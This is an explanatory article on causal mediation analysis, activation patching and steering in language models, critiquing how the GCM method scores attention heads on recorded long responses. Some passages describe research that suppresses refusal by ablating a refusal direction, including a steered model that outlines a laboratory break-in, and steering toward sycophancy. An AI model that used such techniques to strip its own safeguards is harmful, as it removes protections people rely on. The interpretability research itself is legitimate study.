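# Causal mediation analysis for locating what controls a language model's long responses

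## Causal mediation, activation patching and steering: the ideas needed

Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for measuring how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through an intermediate variable. It developed in epidemiology, where the cause is usually a treatment or an exposure and the outcome is a disease. Since 2020 researchers have also applied it to language models, where the cause is a change in the prompt, the outcome is a change in what the model writes, and the intermediate variables are the model's internal components. The interest is partly practical, because a component that carries an effect is a natural place to intervene to control that effect.

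*Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) introduces its method with two prompts that differ by one word: "Talk in prose. What is time?" and "Talk in verse. What is time?" The model answers the first with sentences about the unstoppable flow of events and the second with lines about a river without end. Suppose an engineer wants the model to answer the prose prompt in verse, and wants to do this by changing the model's internals instead of the prompt. She needs to find out which parts to change. If the behaviour lay in a single word, she could alter one part at a time and measure the probability of that word. She can't do this for verse, because it shows in line breaks, rhythm and vocabulary over a hundred tokens, and many different poems would do equally well.

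She could let the model write a full response after each alteration and have a person or another language model judge the result. With 50 prompt pairs, testing each of the 1,200 attention heads in the largest GPT-2 would require generating and judging 60,000 responses. The judgments would also miss most small effects, because an alteration that moves the model a tenth of the way towards verse will usually leave the response in prose.

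### The parts of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token in the text as a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each position is the residual stream: every layer reads it and adds something to it. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, write the step for layer l at token position t as

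h(l, t) = h(l−1, t) + a(l, t) + m(l, t)

where h is the residual stream, a is the output of the layer's attention block and m the output of its MLP block (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). The MLP block computes m from position t alone. The attention block computes a from position t and all positions before it.

An attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel and whose outputs are added together. Each head gives a weight to every earlier position and copies a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current one. Heads are the only components that move information between positions, so the word "verse" in the prompt can influence the eightieth token of the response only through them. This is why Sankaranarayanan and her co-authors chose to search among heads. The activation of a head, or of any other component,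 at a given position is the vector it outputs there.

After the last layer the model turns the residual stream at the current position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write, it picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response r, given a prompt q, is therefore a product over its tokens:

p(r | q) = p(r₁ | q) × p(r₂ | q, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

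Such products are tiny. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum (here about −69.3). The formula works for any text, including a poem that the model would almost never write in answer to the prose prompt.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, asked when one can separate an exposure's direct effect from its effect through an intermediate variable, or mediator. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defined these effects for systems of any form, linear or not. In one of his examples, a drug causes headaches, and patients with headaches take aspirin, a mediator that has its own effect on the disease.

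Some invented numbers make the definitions concrete. Suppose that every patient on the drug takes aspirin, that no other patient does, and that the share who recover is as follows:

| | Without aspirin | With aspirin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the drug | 30% | 35% |
| With the drug | 40% | 70% |

Write Y(1, Z(0)) for the recovery rate when patients get the drug (1) but take the aspirin they would have taken without it (Z(0)), and likewise for the other combinations. Then:

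- The total effect is Y(1, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0)), the change when patients get the drug and behave as they normally would: 70 − 30 = 40 points.
- The direct effect is Y(1, Z(0)) − Y(0, Z(0)), the change when patients get the drug while aspirin stays at its untreated level: 40 − 30 = 10 points.
- The indirect effect is Y(0, Z(1)) − Y(0, Z(0)), the change when patients get no drug but take the aspirin that the drug would have led them to take: 35 − 30 = 5 points.

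Pearl calls these direct and indirect effects "natural" because the mediator takes the value it would have had under one treatment or the other, whereas in a controlled effect the experimenter chooses the mediator's value.

The direct and indirect effects add up to 15 points, but the total effect is 40. The other 25 points appear only when the patient takes both the drug and aspirin, and the direct and indirect effects each leave one of them out. If the bottom right cell were 45%, the two effects would add up to the total, as Pearl shows they always do in a linear system. Pearl gives the extreme case of a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin alone does nothing for this patient, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the treatment cures the patient.

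The total effect always equals the direct effect plus what treated patients lose when they stop taking aspirin, here 10 + 30. Some papers define the indirect effect as that loss, so that the two effects sum to the total; *Network Mendelian randomization*, a paper on causal pathways in genetics, uses this definition. Aspirin's effect is 5 points if measured by adding it for untreated patients, and 30 if measured by removing it from treated ones. In a language model, one can similarly insert a head's verse activation into a run on the prose prompt, or its prose activation into a run on the verse prompt. The two procedures may well rank the heads differently where components interact.

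### Why a model is easier to study than a patient

The term Y(0, Z(1)) is hard to measure because a doctor would have to withhold the drug from a patient and still know how much aspirin that patient would have taken on it. The only way to learn this is to give the drug, and then the patient no longer counts as untreated. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which the same people receive both treatments in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions.

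This difficulty goes away with a language model. Its weights stay fixed, so an experimenter can run the same prompt repeatedly, store any activation, and run the prompt again with that activation changed. The experimenter also doesn't have to guess the causal structure. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of this research, notes that the network's computation graph can serve as the causal graph, with every component a possible mediator between input and output. The mediator can be a whole layer, the output of an MLP block, an attention head, a single neuron (one number within an activation), or a direction in activation space that doesn't line up with any single neuron. The survey finds no mediator that suits every purpose. Finer units are easier to interpret in some cases, but there are many more of them to search.

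Interventions measure how much a component influences the output, which gives them a large advantage over probing, the method that dominated before. A linear probe is a classifier trained to read some concept from activations. It may find the information "this response is in verse" in a head whose output has no influence on whether the response is in verse.

### From the drug trial to the prompt

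Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied the scheme to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, a study of gender bias, mostly in GPT-2. A prompt such as "The nurse said that" takes the place of the patient, and the treatment replaces "nurse" with "man". The mediator is a neuron or an attention head. The outcome is the ratio of the probability that the next word is "he" to the probability that it is "she".

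With "nurse" in the prompt (the untreated case), the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" instead, it gave them 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of about 13.1. Because the ratio varies so much from sentence to sentence, Vig and colleagues report proportional changes. The total effect here is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure an indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt, set one neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man", and computed the proportional change in the same way.

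Vig and colleagues also studied attention heads, using sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In the small GPT-2, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as intervening on all of them. The intervention changed a head's attention weights, which determine the positions it copies from. This is narrower than the intervention in GCM, the procedure of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, which replaces the head's output. The model had to choose between continuations slightly longer than a word, such as "was caring" and "was screaming", and Vig and colleagues scored each by the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

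Vig and colleagues found that the effects of changing attention heads one at a time summed to nearly the effect of changing them all together, with a gap of at most 11.3%. For neurons in the small GPT-2, the separate effects summed to 4.0, while the joint effect was 112.3. They conclude that neurons work in synergy, but some of the gap could come from the ratio scale. Two neurons that each triple the ratio have an effect of 2 apiece and a joint effect of 8, even if neither alters what the other does. On a logarithmic scale, their effects would simply add. Either way, high individual scores don't show what a group of components will do, so anyone who plans to change several at once has to test them together.

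### One activation patch, step by step

Activation patching is the intervention used to measure an indirect effect in a language model. For a single head in the verse example, it takes three runs of the model.

1. Run the model on the contrasting prompt, "Talk in verse. What is time?", and store the output of one head, say head 5 in layer 20, at every token position.
2. Run the model on the original prompt, "Talk in prose. What is time?", change nothing, and note the outcome.
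3. Run the original prompt again. When the computation reaches layer 20, overwrite the output of head 5 with the stored vectors, position by position, and let the later layers compute from there.

The head's indirect effect is the change in the outcome between the second run and the third. In the third run, everything below layer 20 and every other head in that layer keeps its activation from the prose prompt, while the later layers respond to the one replacement. Overwriting position by position requires prompts that line up token for token, which is one reason to use pairs that differ in a single word.

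Mueller and colleagues list two common alternatives to taking the replacement from a contrasting prompt: the component's average activation over many inputs, and zero. Setting the output to zero, called a knockout, resembles Pearl's controlled effect because the experimenter picks the value. It shows whether the component is necessary for the model's behavior, but it cannot show what the component would have contributed under the verse prompt.

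What patching can detect depends on the pair of prompts. Stolfo and colleagues patched attention and MLP blocks in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J while it answered questions like "What is the sum of 25 and 7?". When the second question had different numbers and a different answer, they found large effects at the last token for attention blocks in layers 11 to 18 and for MLP blocks around layer 20. When the second question had different numbers but the same answer, such as the sum of 14 and 18, the effect of those MLP blocks fell sharply, while the pattern for attention hardly changed. So the attention blocks seem to bring the operands to the end of the prompt, and the MLP blocks around layer 20 seem to add the result, a difference that the first kind of pair alone would not have shown.

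### Steering

Steering means changing activations while the model writes, to make its response show more or less of some behaviour. The usual method, as *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes it, is to pick a concept, compute a steering vector that represents the concept's direction among the activations, and add this vector at chosen layers during generation. The vector is often computed from contrasting prompts. An early method took the difference in activations between a pair such as "Love" and "Hate", and a later one averaged such differences over many examples. Unlike patching, which inserts an activation that a real prompt produced, steering can push activations to values that no prompt produces. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) concludes that successful steering may therefore show how to control a network's reasoning without showing how the network reasons. Mediation analysis helps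 the engineer choose where to steer by ranking the components, and the engineer then steers the highest-ranked ones.

### From single words to whole responses

After 2020 other groups applied the scheme to subject–verb agreement, factual recall and arithmetic. In all of these tasks one token can represent the whole answer, and researchers made sure that it did. Stolfo and colleagues mostly kept their numbers between 1 and 300, because GPT-J's tokenizer splits larger ones into several tokens. Work on steering used similar proxies, such as counting the word "wedding" or treating the phrase "As an AI" as a sign of refusal. These are easy to compute and may be good enough for a narrow behaviour, but no such word or phrase identifies flattery or verse.

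*Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, presented at an ICML machine learning workshop in July 2025, describes an earlier version of GCM called contrastive causal mediation. The method avoids having to judge new text for every component. It uses pairs of texts written in advance, one that shows successful steering and one that does not. It computes the difference between the probabilities the model gives the two texts, then estimates how much an intervention on each head would shift that difference. This measure can pick up effects too small to change a judge's verdict, and nobody has to read any outputs. The paper tests the method on refusal, sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user) and style transfer, and reports that all three variants beat both linear probes and a random choice of heads.

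The GCM preprint followed in February 2026, with the same three behaviours and three models of 10 to 14 billion parameters. It patches a head and scores it by the relative probability of two recorded long responses. Its claim is narrower than the workshop paper's. Patching and a gradient-based approximation of it did better than probes and random choice on average, but the knockout-based variant did worse than both.

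## Choosing what to measure on a recorded response

Measuring the effect of an activation patch requires an outcome, a number that shows how far the patch has moved the response. When Vig and colleagues studied pronouns, they used the ratio of the probability of "he" to that of "she". For verse, the natural outcome would be the probability that the model answers in verse, which is the sum of p(r | q) over every response r that counts as verse. This sum is infeasible to compute, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of just 20 tokens, and someone would have to decide which of them are verse. An experimenter could estimate it by letting the model write many responses and judging each one, but she wants to avoid that work. Any measure that takes less work replaces the behaviour with the probabilities of particular tokens, and she has to choose which tokens to use and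 how to combine them.

The choice of outcome can change which components patching identifies as important. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right next word is "Mary". Earlier work had identified the heads involved, including two that work against the right name. Patching detected only one of these two when the outcome was the probability of the right name, but both when it was the difference between the two names' logits (the raw scores from which the model computes token probabilities). This is probably because a probability near zero can't fall much further, which can hide the effect of a head that lowers it. The choice mattered less in *Weight Patching* (2026), which compares an outcome based on the model's internal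 vectors with one based on its output probabilities and reports nearly the same heads and neurons for both.

### The first token and the marker phrase

Of the three behaviours in the GCM paper, refusal is the easiest to reduce to a few tokens, because chat models refuse in stock phrases. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used two outcomes of this kind. Their refusal score is 1 if a response contains any of twelve phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "As an AI" or "I cannot", and 0 otherwise. It requires a finished response, which in their experiments could run to 512 tokens. Their refusal metric requires only the model's prediction for the first token. For each model family they picked the one or two tokens that open most refusals ("I" for Llama, "I" and "As" for Qwen), added up the probabilities of these tokens to get P, and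 took the log-odds:

refusal metric = log( P / (1 − P) )

Log-odds separate values that look alike as probabilities. A P of 0.99 gives 4.6 and a P of 0.9999 gives 9.2.

The metric made a large search practical. Arditi and colleagues had candidate steering vectors from several token positions in every layer. They computed the metric on 32 harmful prompts with the candidate's direction removed from the activations, and on 32 harmless prompts with the candidate added. For the vector they chose in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the average was −9.7 on the harmful prompts and 7.7 on the harmless ones, which correspond to refusal probabilities of about 0.006% and 99.95%. The search took about an hour for the largest models, which have about 70 billion parameters. They then tested the chosen vectors on full responses, using the refusal score and a separate safety classifier.

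Later work supports the first token as a sign of refusal, with some reservations. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) checks it on questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with 8 or 10 responses per question. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the chosen tokens open the large majority of refusals and almost no compliant answers. Llama's other answers most often open with "The" (31.2%) or "To" (28.2%). *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses a longer opening, the log probability of "I can't", in a 3-billion-parameter Llama. This phrase accounts for about 88% of the refusals in a set of 11,000 labelled prompts. Yet a random refused prompt gives the phrase a higher log probability than a random answered prompt only about 76% of the time, where chance would give 50%. One probable reason is that the refusal label also covers responses that redirect the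 user or decline only part of the request, which may well open differently.

An experimenter can use a larger set of tokens. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses eight refusal tokens, including "Sorry" and "unable", and eight compliance tokens, including "Sure" and "Step". It also repeats the measurement with 16 pairs of arbitrary token sets of the same size. A component that affects the refusal tokens no more than the arbitrary ones probably has a strong effect on tokens in general. This control takes little extra work and would suit any outcome based on chosen tokens.

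Even for refusal, such outcomes fail in several ways. In an example from Arditi and colleagues, a steered model is asked to prove that the Earth is flat and explains that it is round. This counts as compliance because the answer contains none of the twelve phrases. Another model's response counts as refusal because it opens with "As an AI language model, I cannot", even though it then outlines how to break into a laboratory. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues object that phrase matching can confuse a manner of speaking with refusal and so overestimate how often a model refuses. They used judge models instead, which gave more conservative refusal rates.

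Measuring only the first token can also lead researchers to the wrong components. An intervention can score well just by making the model less likely to write "I", without affecting whatever led it to refuse. This is most likely near the end of the network, where activations lie close to the directions that represent single output tokens. Arditi and colleagues therefore excluded every candidate from the last fifth of the layers. They also cite a study by Panickssery and colleagues in which a steering vector built from multiple-choice questions controlled refusal in multiple-choice answers but not in long responses.

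Flattery and verse have no such opening phrase. In one sample from the GCM paper, the model's flattering comment on a haiku about spring rain opens with "The haiku you've shared" and its critical comment opens with "While the haiku you've shared". "While" may hint at a reservation to come, but plenty of criticism begins with "The". Asked what sorrow is, the model begins its prose answer with "Sorrow" and, after steering, its verse answer with "hides", and neither word indicates whether the answer is prose or verse.

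### The outcome in GCM

GCM uses every token of two recorded responses. Call the original prompt q, the response that the model wrote to it o, and the response that it wrote to the contrasting prompt c. Let p_Z stand for the model's probabilities when head Z carries its activation from the contrasting prompt. The score of the head on this pair is

score(Z) = log p_Z(c | q) − log p_Z(o | q)

In the verse example, the experimenter patches one head during a run on the prose prompt and feeds in the recorded poem token by token (teacher forcing). She adds up the log probabilities of the poem's tokens, does the same with the recorded prose answer, and subtracts. If the poem has m tokens and the prose answer n, the score written out is

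score(Z) = [log p_Z(c₁ | q) + log p_Z(c₂ | q, c₁) + … + log p_Z(cₘ | q, c₁, …, cₘ₋₁)]
− [log p_Z(o₁ | q) + log p_Z(o₂ | q, o₁) + … + log p_Z(oₙ | q, o₁, …, oₙ₋₁)]

A score of −50 means that, with this head patched, the poem is e⁵⁰ times less probable than the prose answer. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compute the score over 50 pairs and rank the heads by it.

If each response had only one token, this score would be the logit difference, the metric that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust most when several disagree. Two tokens that compete for the same position share the constant that turns logits into probabilities, so it cancels in the difference. In a long response, it cancels only through the first position where the two texts differ, which is often the first token. After that, the model predicts the poem's tokens from verse and the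 prose tokens from prose, so the constants differ. The score therefore shares a weakness of plain log probabilities that Heimersheim and Nanda call saturation, though the GCM paper doesn't discuss it. A token that is already almost certain can gain very little log probability but can lose a lot. Recorded responses contain many such tokens, such as the later pieces of a long word.

### The missing unpatched value

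Sankaranarayanan and colleagues call their score an indirect effect, but their published formula contains only the outcome with the head patched, whereas Pearl's indirect effect is a change in the outcome. Zhang and Nanda subtract the outcome of the unpatched run and divide by the difference in outcome between the runs on the two prompts. A result of 0 means the patch did not change the outcome, and a result of 1 means it had as much effect as changing the prompt.

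For GCM the missing term is

b = log p(c | q) − log p(o | q)

with no head patched. It depends on the prompt and the two recorded responses but not on the head, so leaving it out shifts every head's score by the same amount and the ranking stands. What suffers is the sign. The following numbers are invented, and the argument is not in the paper. Suppose b is −90 for a pair of verse and prose responses, head A scores −84 and head B scores −93. Both scores are negative, but head A has moved the model 6 units towards the poem and head B has moved it 3 units away.

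The opposite can also happen. Suppose a helpful answer of 128 tokens has a log probability of −45 and a refusal of 40 tokens has a log probability of −30. The model would almost never give this refusal, yet b is +15 because the helpful answer is much longer and each extra token lowers its log probability. Every head that has no effect then scores +15. Anyone who wants to know whether a head helps should compute b once per pair, which takes two extra runs of the model, and subtract it from the head's score.

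Dividing, as Zhang and Nanda do, requires more care. Dividing by one average over the whole dataset doesn't change the ranking, but dividing separately for each pair can, because pairs on which the prompts make little difference then count for more. Without any division, the pairs with the largest swings in log probability dominate the ranking.

Subtracting b leaves another source of false positives. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a difference can rise because the favoured answer became more likely or because the other answer became less likely. The second is a particular risk when a patch merely damages the model, since damage makes previously likely answers less likely. GCM faces this risk because it uses greedy decoding to generate the recorded prose answer, so each token in that answer starts out as the most probable one under the prose prompt.

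Suppose a patch keeps 95% of the model's prediction and spreads the other 5% of the probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A token with a probability of 0.9 loses about 0.05 in log probability. A token with a probability of one in a million gains about 0.37, even though the patch has nothing to do with verse. The simplest safeguard is to record the log probabilities of the poem and the prose answer separately and check whether the poem's rose. A head that only lowers the probability of the prose answer is a doubtful mediator of verse.

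### Responses of unequal length

Damage doesn't cancel in the difference when one response is longer, because the loss adds up over more tokens. Suppose a patch lowers the log probability of every token in both responses by 0.05. The 128-token helpful answer loses 6.4 in total and the 40-token refusal loses 2.0. The score rises by −2.0 − (−6.4) = 4.4 towards refusal, which makes the refusal about 80 times more probable relative to the helpful answer, even though nothing in the patch favoured refusal. If the refusal were the longer response, the same patch would lower the head's score instead.

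Dividing each log probability by the length of its response solves this:

average score(Z) = (1/m) log p_Z(c | q) − (1/n) log p_Z(o | q)

In the example, both averages fall by 0.05 and the score does not change. The published formula does not divide by response length. How much this affected the paper's rankings depends on how long the recorded responses were. The paper reports a length of about 128 tokens for the contrasting responses, and if every recorded response were that long, sums and averages would rank the heads identically. But its printed samples, taken before and after steering, suggest that the behaviours differ in length. A speech about peace runs to more than 200 words before breaking off mid-sentence, while the refusal to write it takes about 75. The prose definition of sorrow has 31 words, and the verse on sorrow has 12.

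Averaging dilutes an effect concentrated in a few tokens. A head that raises the log-probability of the first token of a 40-token refusal by 2.0 raises the average by 0.05, as much as a head that raises all forty by 0.05. In a 128-token response, the same first-token effect would raise the average by only about 0.016. The average is also harder to interpret than the sum, which is the log of the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. One compromise is to cut the longer response to the length of the shorter one and keep the sum. This removes the spurious 4.4 and leaves the first token at full weight, but it discards any effect on the later tokens of the longer response.

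Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing many outcomes and comparing them, since this adds little work once the model has run. For GCM, this means storing the log probability of every token instead of only the total. The experimenter can then compute sums, averages and truncated sums without patching again.

### One decisive token or many small shifts

Two heads can have similar totals but affect individual tokens very differently. In this example, invented for this report, the contrasting response has eight tokens and neither head affects the original response. Head A raises the log probability of the first token by 2.0 and leaves the others unchanged, while Head B raises the log probability of each token by 0.2.

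| Way of combining the tokens | Head A | Head B | Higher score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 2.0 | 1.6 | A |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.20 | A |
| First token only | 2.0 | 0.2 | A |
| Median token | 0 | 0.2 | B |

The ranking by sum depends on the length of the response. The two heads tie at ten tokens. At 128 tokens, head B's sum reaches 25.6 if its small effect persists throughout, while head A's stays at 2.0, and only the first-token outcome still ranks head A higher. GCM's formula therefore tends to rank heads with small, persistent effects higher when the recorded responses are long, and heads with one strong effect higher when they are short.

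Which of the two heads an engineer should choose depends on the behaviour. For refusal, head A may be the better choice. Raising the logit of "I" by 2.0 multiplies the odds of that opening by about 7.4, and a model that has written "I cannot" will usually go on to refuse. This later effect appears only in free generation, because under teacher forcing the experimenter supplies the "I" whatever the head does. For verse, a head that keeps raising the probability of short lines and images is more likely to carry the style than one that raises only the probability of the word "River".

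A single odd token has little effect on the median, but the median can also miss effects on many tokens, which makes it a poor main outcome. If a head raises 60 of 128 tokens by 1.0 and leaves the rest unchanged, its median effect is zero. The median works better as a check on the sum. When a head has a high sum and a median near zero, its effect is concentrated in some of the tokens, and it is worth looking at which ones. Plotting the difference between two competing tokens at each position gives more detail, and researchers use such plots to trace how a steering vector acts.

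### What one recorded response can stand for

GCM records one response per prompt, so a high score for a head means that the head makes one particular poem more likely relative to one particular piece of prose. An engineer who wants verse has to assume that this effect carries over to verse in general, and the assumption can fail in two ways. Suppose the recorded poem for "What is time?" is about a river. Patching one head may make the model answer with good verse on nearly every attempt, but if those poems are about clocks and shadows, the recorded poem may remain as improbable as before, and the head gets a low score. Patching another head may make "river", "flows" and "silent" more likely wherever they would fit, without producing a single line break, and that head may get a high score.

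Two features of the method reduce the problem. First, the score adds up predictions token by token, so a head can raise it by making a line break more likely in the right place, even if it doesn't make the opening mention of a river more likely. Second, the dataset has 50 pairs, and the poems about time, truth and sorrow share few words, so a preference for any one word should largely average out while the preference for line breaks and short clauses remains.

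Averaging over pairs cannot remove features other than verse that all the poems share. The same model wrote them all by greedy decoding, so a common opening or a tendency to rhyme would recur across the whole set, and a head responsible for that pattern could be mistaken for one responsible for verse. In the sycophancy pairs, comments on a haiku tend to quote it, as both printed samples do. Measuring the quoted words can detect damage to the model, but not whether the comment flatters.

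One remedy, which is not part of GCM, is to record several responses for each prompt. The experimenter lets the model answer the verse prompt five times with some randomness, has a judge model confirm that each answer is verse, and does the same for prose. Averaging the log probabilities of the five poems is more useful here than adding up their probabilities. The ideal outcome is the total probability of all verse, but in practice the sum depends almost entirely on the likeliest poem. Suppose two poems have log probabilities of −90 and −110, and a patch raises the second to −95. The log of their total probability rises by less than 0.01, while the average of their log probabilities rises by 7.5. Ideally, the experimenter divides each log probability by the length of its poem before averaging.

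With 1,200 heads and 50 pairs, GCM's patching variant needs 120,000 patched runs if each prompt has one reference, one run for each head and each of the 100 recorded responses. Five references per prompt would require 600,000. These runs don't require the model to generate text, but the increase is large enough that an experimenter might first score every head with one reference, then re-score the top hundred with five.

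Another way to depend less on particular words is to compare the model's whole prediction at each position, that is, the probabilities of all possible next tokens. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) does this on a fixed continuation of six tokens. It runs a model in two conditions, measures how far the predictions differ (J_base), inserts an activation from one run into the other, and measures the remaining difference (J_patch). The result is

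M = 1 − J_patch / J_base

with values below 0 set to 0. An M of 1 means that the patch closed the gap entirely. Applied to GCM, the experimenter would feed in the recorded poem after the verse prompt and after the prose prompt, and measure how much of the gap between the two sets of predictions each head closes. A head would get credit for favouring any word that the verse prompt favours, whether or not the recorded poem uses it.

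This outcome has drawbacks too. Setting negative values to 0 hides heads that widen the gap. The context at each position still comes from a single poem. A measure over all tokens also picks up every kind of difference between the two runs, a drawback that Heimersheim and Nanda note for a closely related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This outcome is probably best used as a second check on heads that GCM's score already ranks near the top.

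An experimenter with several references can test how much the ranking of heads depends on the references' wording, whichever outcome she chooses. She ranks the heads separately with each half of the references and compares the top 60 heads in the two lists. With 1,200 heads, two random selections of 60 would share about three. If the two top-60 lists share forty heads, the wording matters little, but if they share ten, much of the ranking reflects the particular poems.

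## Effects that pass through the model's own text

All the outcomes described so far are measured by giving the model a text written in advance and reading off probabilities. When the model writes its own response, each token it picks becomes input for the next. A patch can therefore change the fiftieth word either by still altering the model's predictions at that point or by having changed the fifth word, which then influenced the words after it.

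### The causal graph for three tokens

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, describe text generation as a causal graph. Each token depends on the prompt q, on all the tokens before it, and on a random draw U that settles which of the probable tokens the model picks. With a patched head Z added to their graph, a response of three tokens looks like this:

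- y₁ depends on q, Z and U₁
- y₂ depends on q, Z, y₁ and U₂
- y₃ depends on q, Z, y₁, y₂ and U₃

Z affects all three tokens even if the patch changes the head's output only at positions in the prompt, because heads in later layers copy information from those positions whenever the model computes a new token. The head can influence the third token along four paths:

- directly: Z → y₃
- through the text: Z → y₁ → y₃, Z → y₂ → y₃, and Z → y₁ → y₂ → y₃

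The number of paths doubles with each additional token. About 6 × 10²⁹ paths lead to the hundredth token, and all but one pass through the model's earlier text.

Teacher forcing blocks the paths through the text, which free generation leaves open. If the experimenter sets y₁ and y₂ to the words of a recorded poem, the head can no longer change them, and only the direct path Z → y₃ remains. Pearl calls the effect along this path a controlled direct effect, with the text as the mediator. The GCM score sums one such effect for every token of the two recorded responses.

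### A head that changes only the opening

In this invented example, a model responds to a harmless request and opens with either "I" or "Here". It refuses 95% of the time after "I" and 1% of the time after "Here". Two heads are candidates for steering towards refusal. The first, the opening head, raises the probability of "I" from 2% to 50% and has no direct effect on any later token. The second, the wording head, raises the log probability of every token in a recorded 40-token refusal by 0.15. It barely affects the recorded helpful answer and doesn't change how often the model refuses after either opening.

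| | No patch | Opening head | Wording head |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of opening with "I" | 2% | 50% | 2.3% |
| Change in the GCM score | 0 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Refusals in free generation | 2.9% | 48% | 3.2% |

The score ranks the wording head higher, with or without division by length, although the opening head is the one that controls refusal.

Teacher forcing gives the exact probability that the patched model, sampling freely, would write this refusal word for word. Patching the wording head makes this refusal about 400 times more likely, but most of the added probability comes from other refusals. Patching the opening head makes every refusal that begins with "I" 25 times more likely.

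If the model always picks the most likely token, an intervention can act through the text only by changing which token is most likely. Raising the probability of "I" from 2% to 49% changes no response if another token has the remaining 51%, but raising it to 51% changes every response.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues rank heads on recorded responses but evaluate the steering on newly generated ones. This evaluation can show that the selected heads fail to steer, but it is much less likely to reveal a useful head that the ranking left out.

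### Separating the two routes

An experimenter can separate the two routes by treating the text as a mediator, like the aspirin in the drug example. To measure the route through the text, she lets the patched model write the first 20 tokens, then removes the patch and lets the model continue. To measure the direct route, she has the patched model continue from 20 tokens written by the unpatched model. Once the patched model starts writing, its later tokens also depend on its own text, so this method separates the routes only for the first 20 tokens.

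To save time, models store information from earlier positions instead of recomputing it for each new token. These stored values keep the effect of a patch, so removing the patch requires rerunning the prompt and the opening from scratch. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) uses the same persistence by changing the stored values once instead of intervening at every token.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) feed the model a fixed response token by token and compare its steered and unsteered predictions at each position. They do this with both a steered response, which is a refusal or compliance, and an unsteered one. They skip positions where both predictions favour the same token. At a skipped position in a steered response, the preceding text is enough to make the unsteered model choose the same next token. The share of skipped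 positions could therefore be a rough measure of how much of a steered response follows from its own text, though it would include tokens that are obvious in any context.

### Comparing the same response with and without a patch

When responses are sampled randomly, two runs on the same prompt can differ even if nothing else has changed. Independent samples are enough to compare refusal rates with and without a patch, but they can't show what a particular response would have been with the patch. To find that out, the experimenter has to reuse the original run's random draws in the patched run.

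Chatzi and colleagues do this with the Gumbel-max trick, as do Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, who worked independently. At each position the sampler draws a number U(v) for every token v in the vocabulary, using the formula U = −log(−log u) with u uniform between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the largest sum:

y = the token v that maximises log p(v) + U(v)

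This selects each token v with probability exactly p(v), but it keeps the randomness, U, separate from the model's computation, p, so the experimenter can change p with a patch and keep U fixed.

In the opening-head example, log p without the patch is −3.9 for "I" and −0.02 for "Here". If the draws are 3.0 for "I" and 0.4 for "Here", the sums are −0.9 and 0.4, and the model writes "Here". With the patch, both log probabilities are −0.7, so the same draws give sums of 2.3 and −0.3, and the model writes "I", which probably starts a refusal. If the draws are instead 0.2 and 1.1, the model writes "Here" in both cases, and the patch leaves the response unchanged.

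Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at every step and restore it position by position when the model continues from an edited response. They point out that reusing the random seed isn't enough, because the input is longer than in the original run and the draws would fall on the wrong positions.

In one of their examples, changing a character's name changed how a story ended. Llama 3 8B wrote about a Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island, reaches for its gold and ends up alone. They changed the name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest with the same random draws. The next sentence stayed the same, but then the story diverged, and Maeve ends up reunited with her lost love. With fresh draws, the text diverged after a few words. They also replaced single tokens in responses to 2,000 user questions. In both models they tested, the regenerated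 text stayed closer to the original when it used the same draws.

Chatzi and colleagues then used the method to separate a direct effect from a total effect. The models generated fictional census records, listing each person's attributes in a fixed order, with sex near the beginning and income near the end. To measure the direct effect of sex on income, they changed the sex, kept the attributes in between, such as marital status and occupation, and regenerated the income. For the total effect, they regenerated those attributes too. In Llama's 114 records, changing a man to a woman mostly lowered the income or left it unchanged, and the reverse change mostly raised it or left it unchanged. The total effect varied more from person to person. The generated men and women had the same median income, so comparing the two groups' medians would have missed the effect.

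Ravfogel and colleagues extend the construction to text whose random draws nobody stored. Given an observed sentence and the model's logits at each position, they work backwards:

1. Draw the winning sum, the one for the observed token, from a Gumbel distribution centred on the log of the summed exponentials of all logits.
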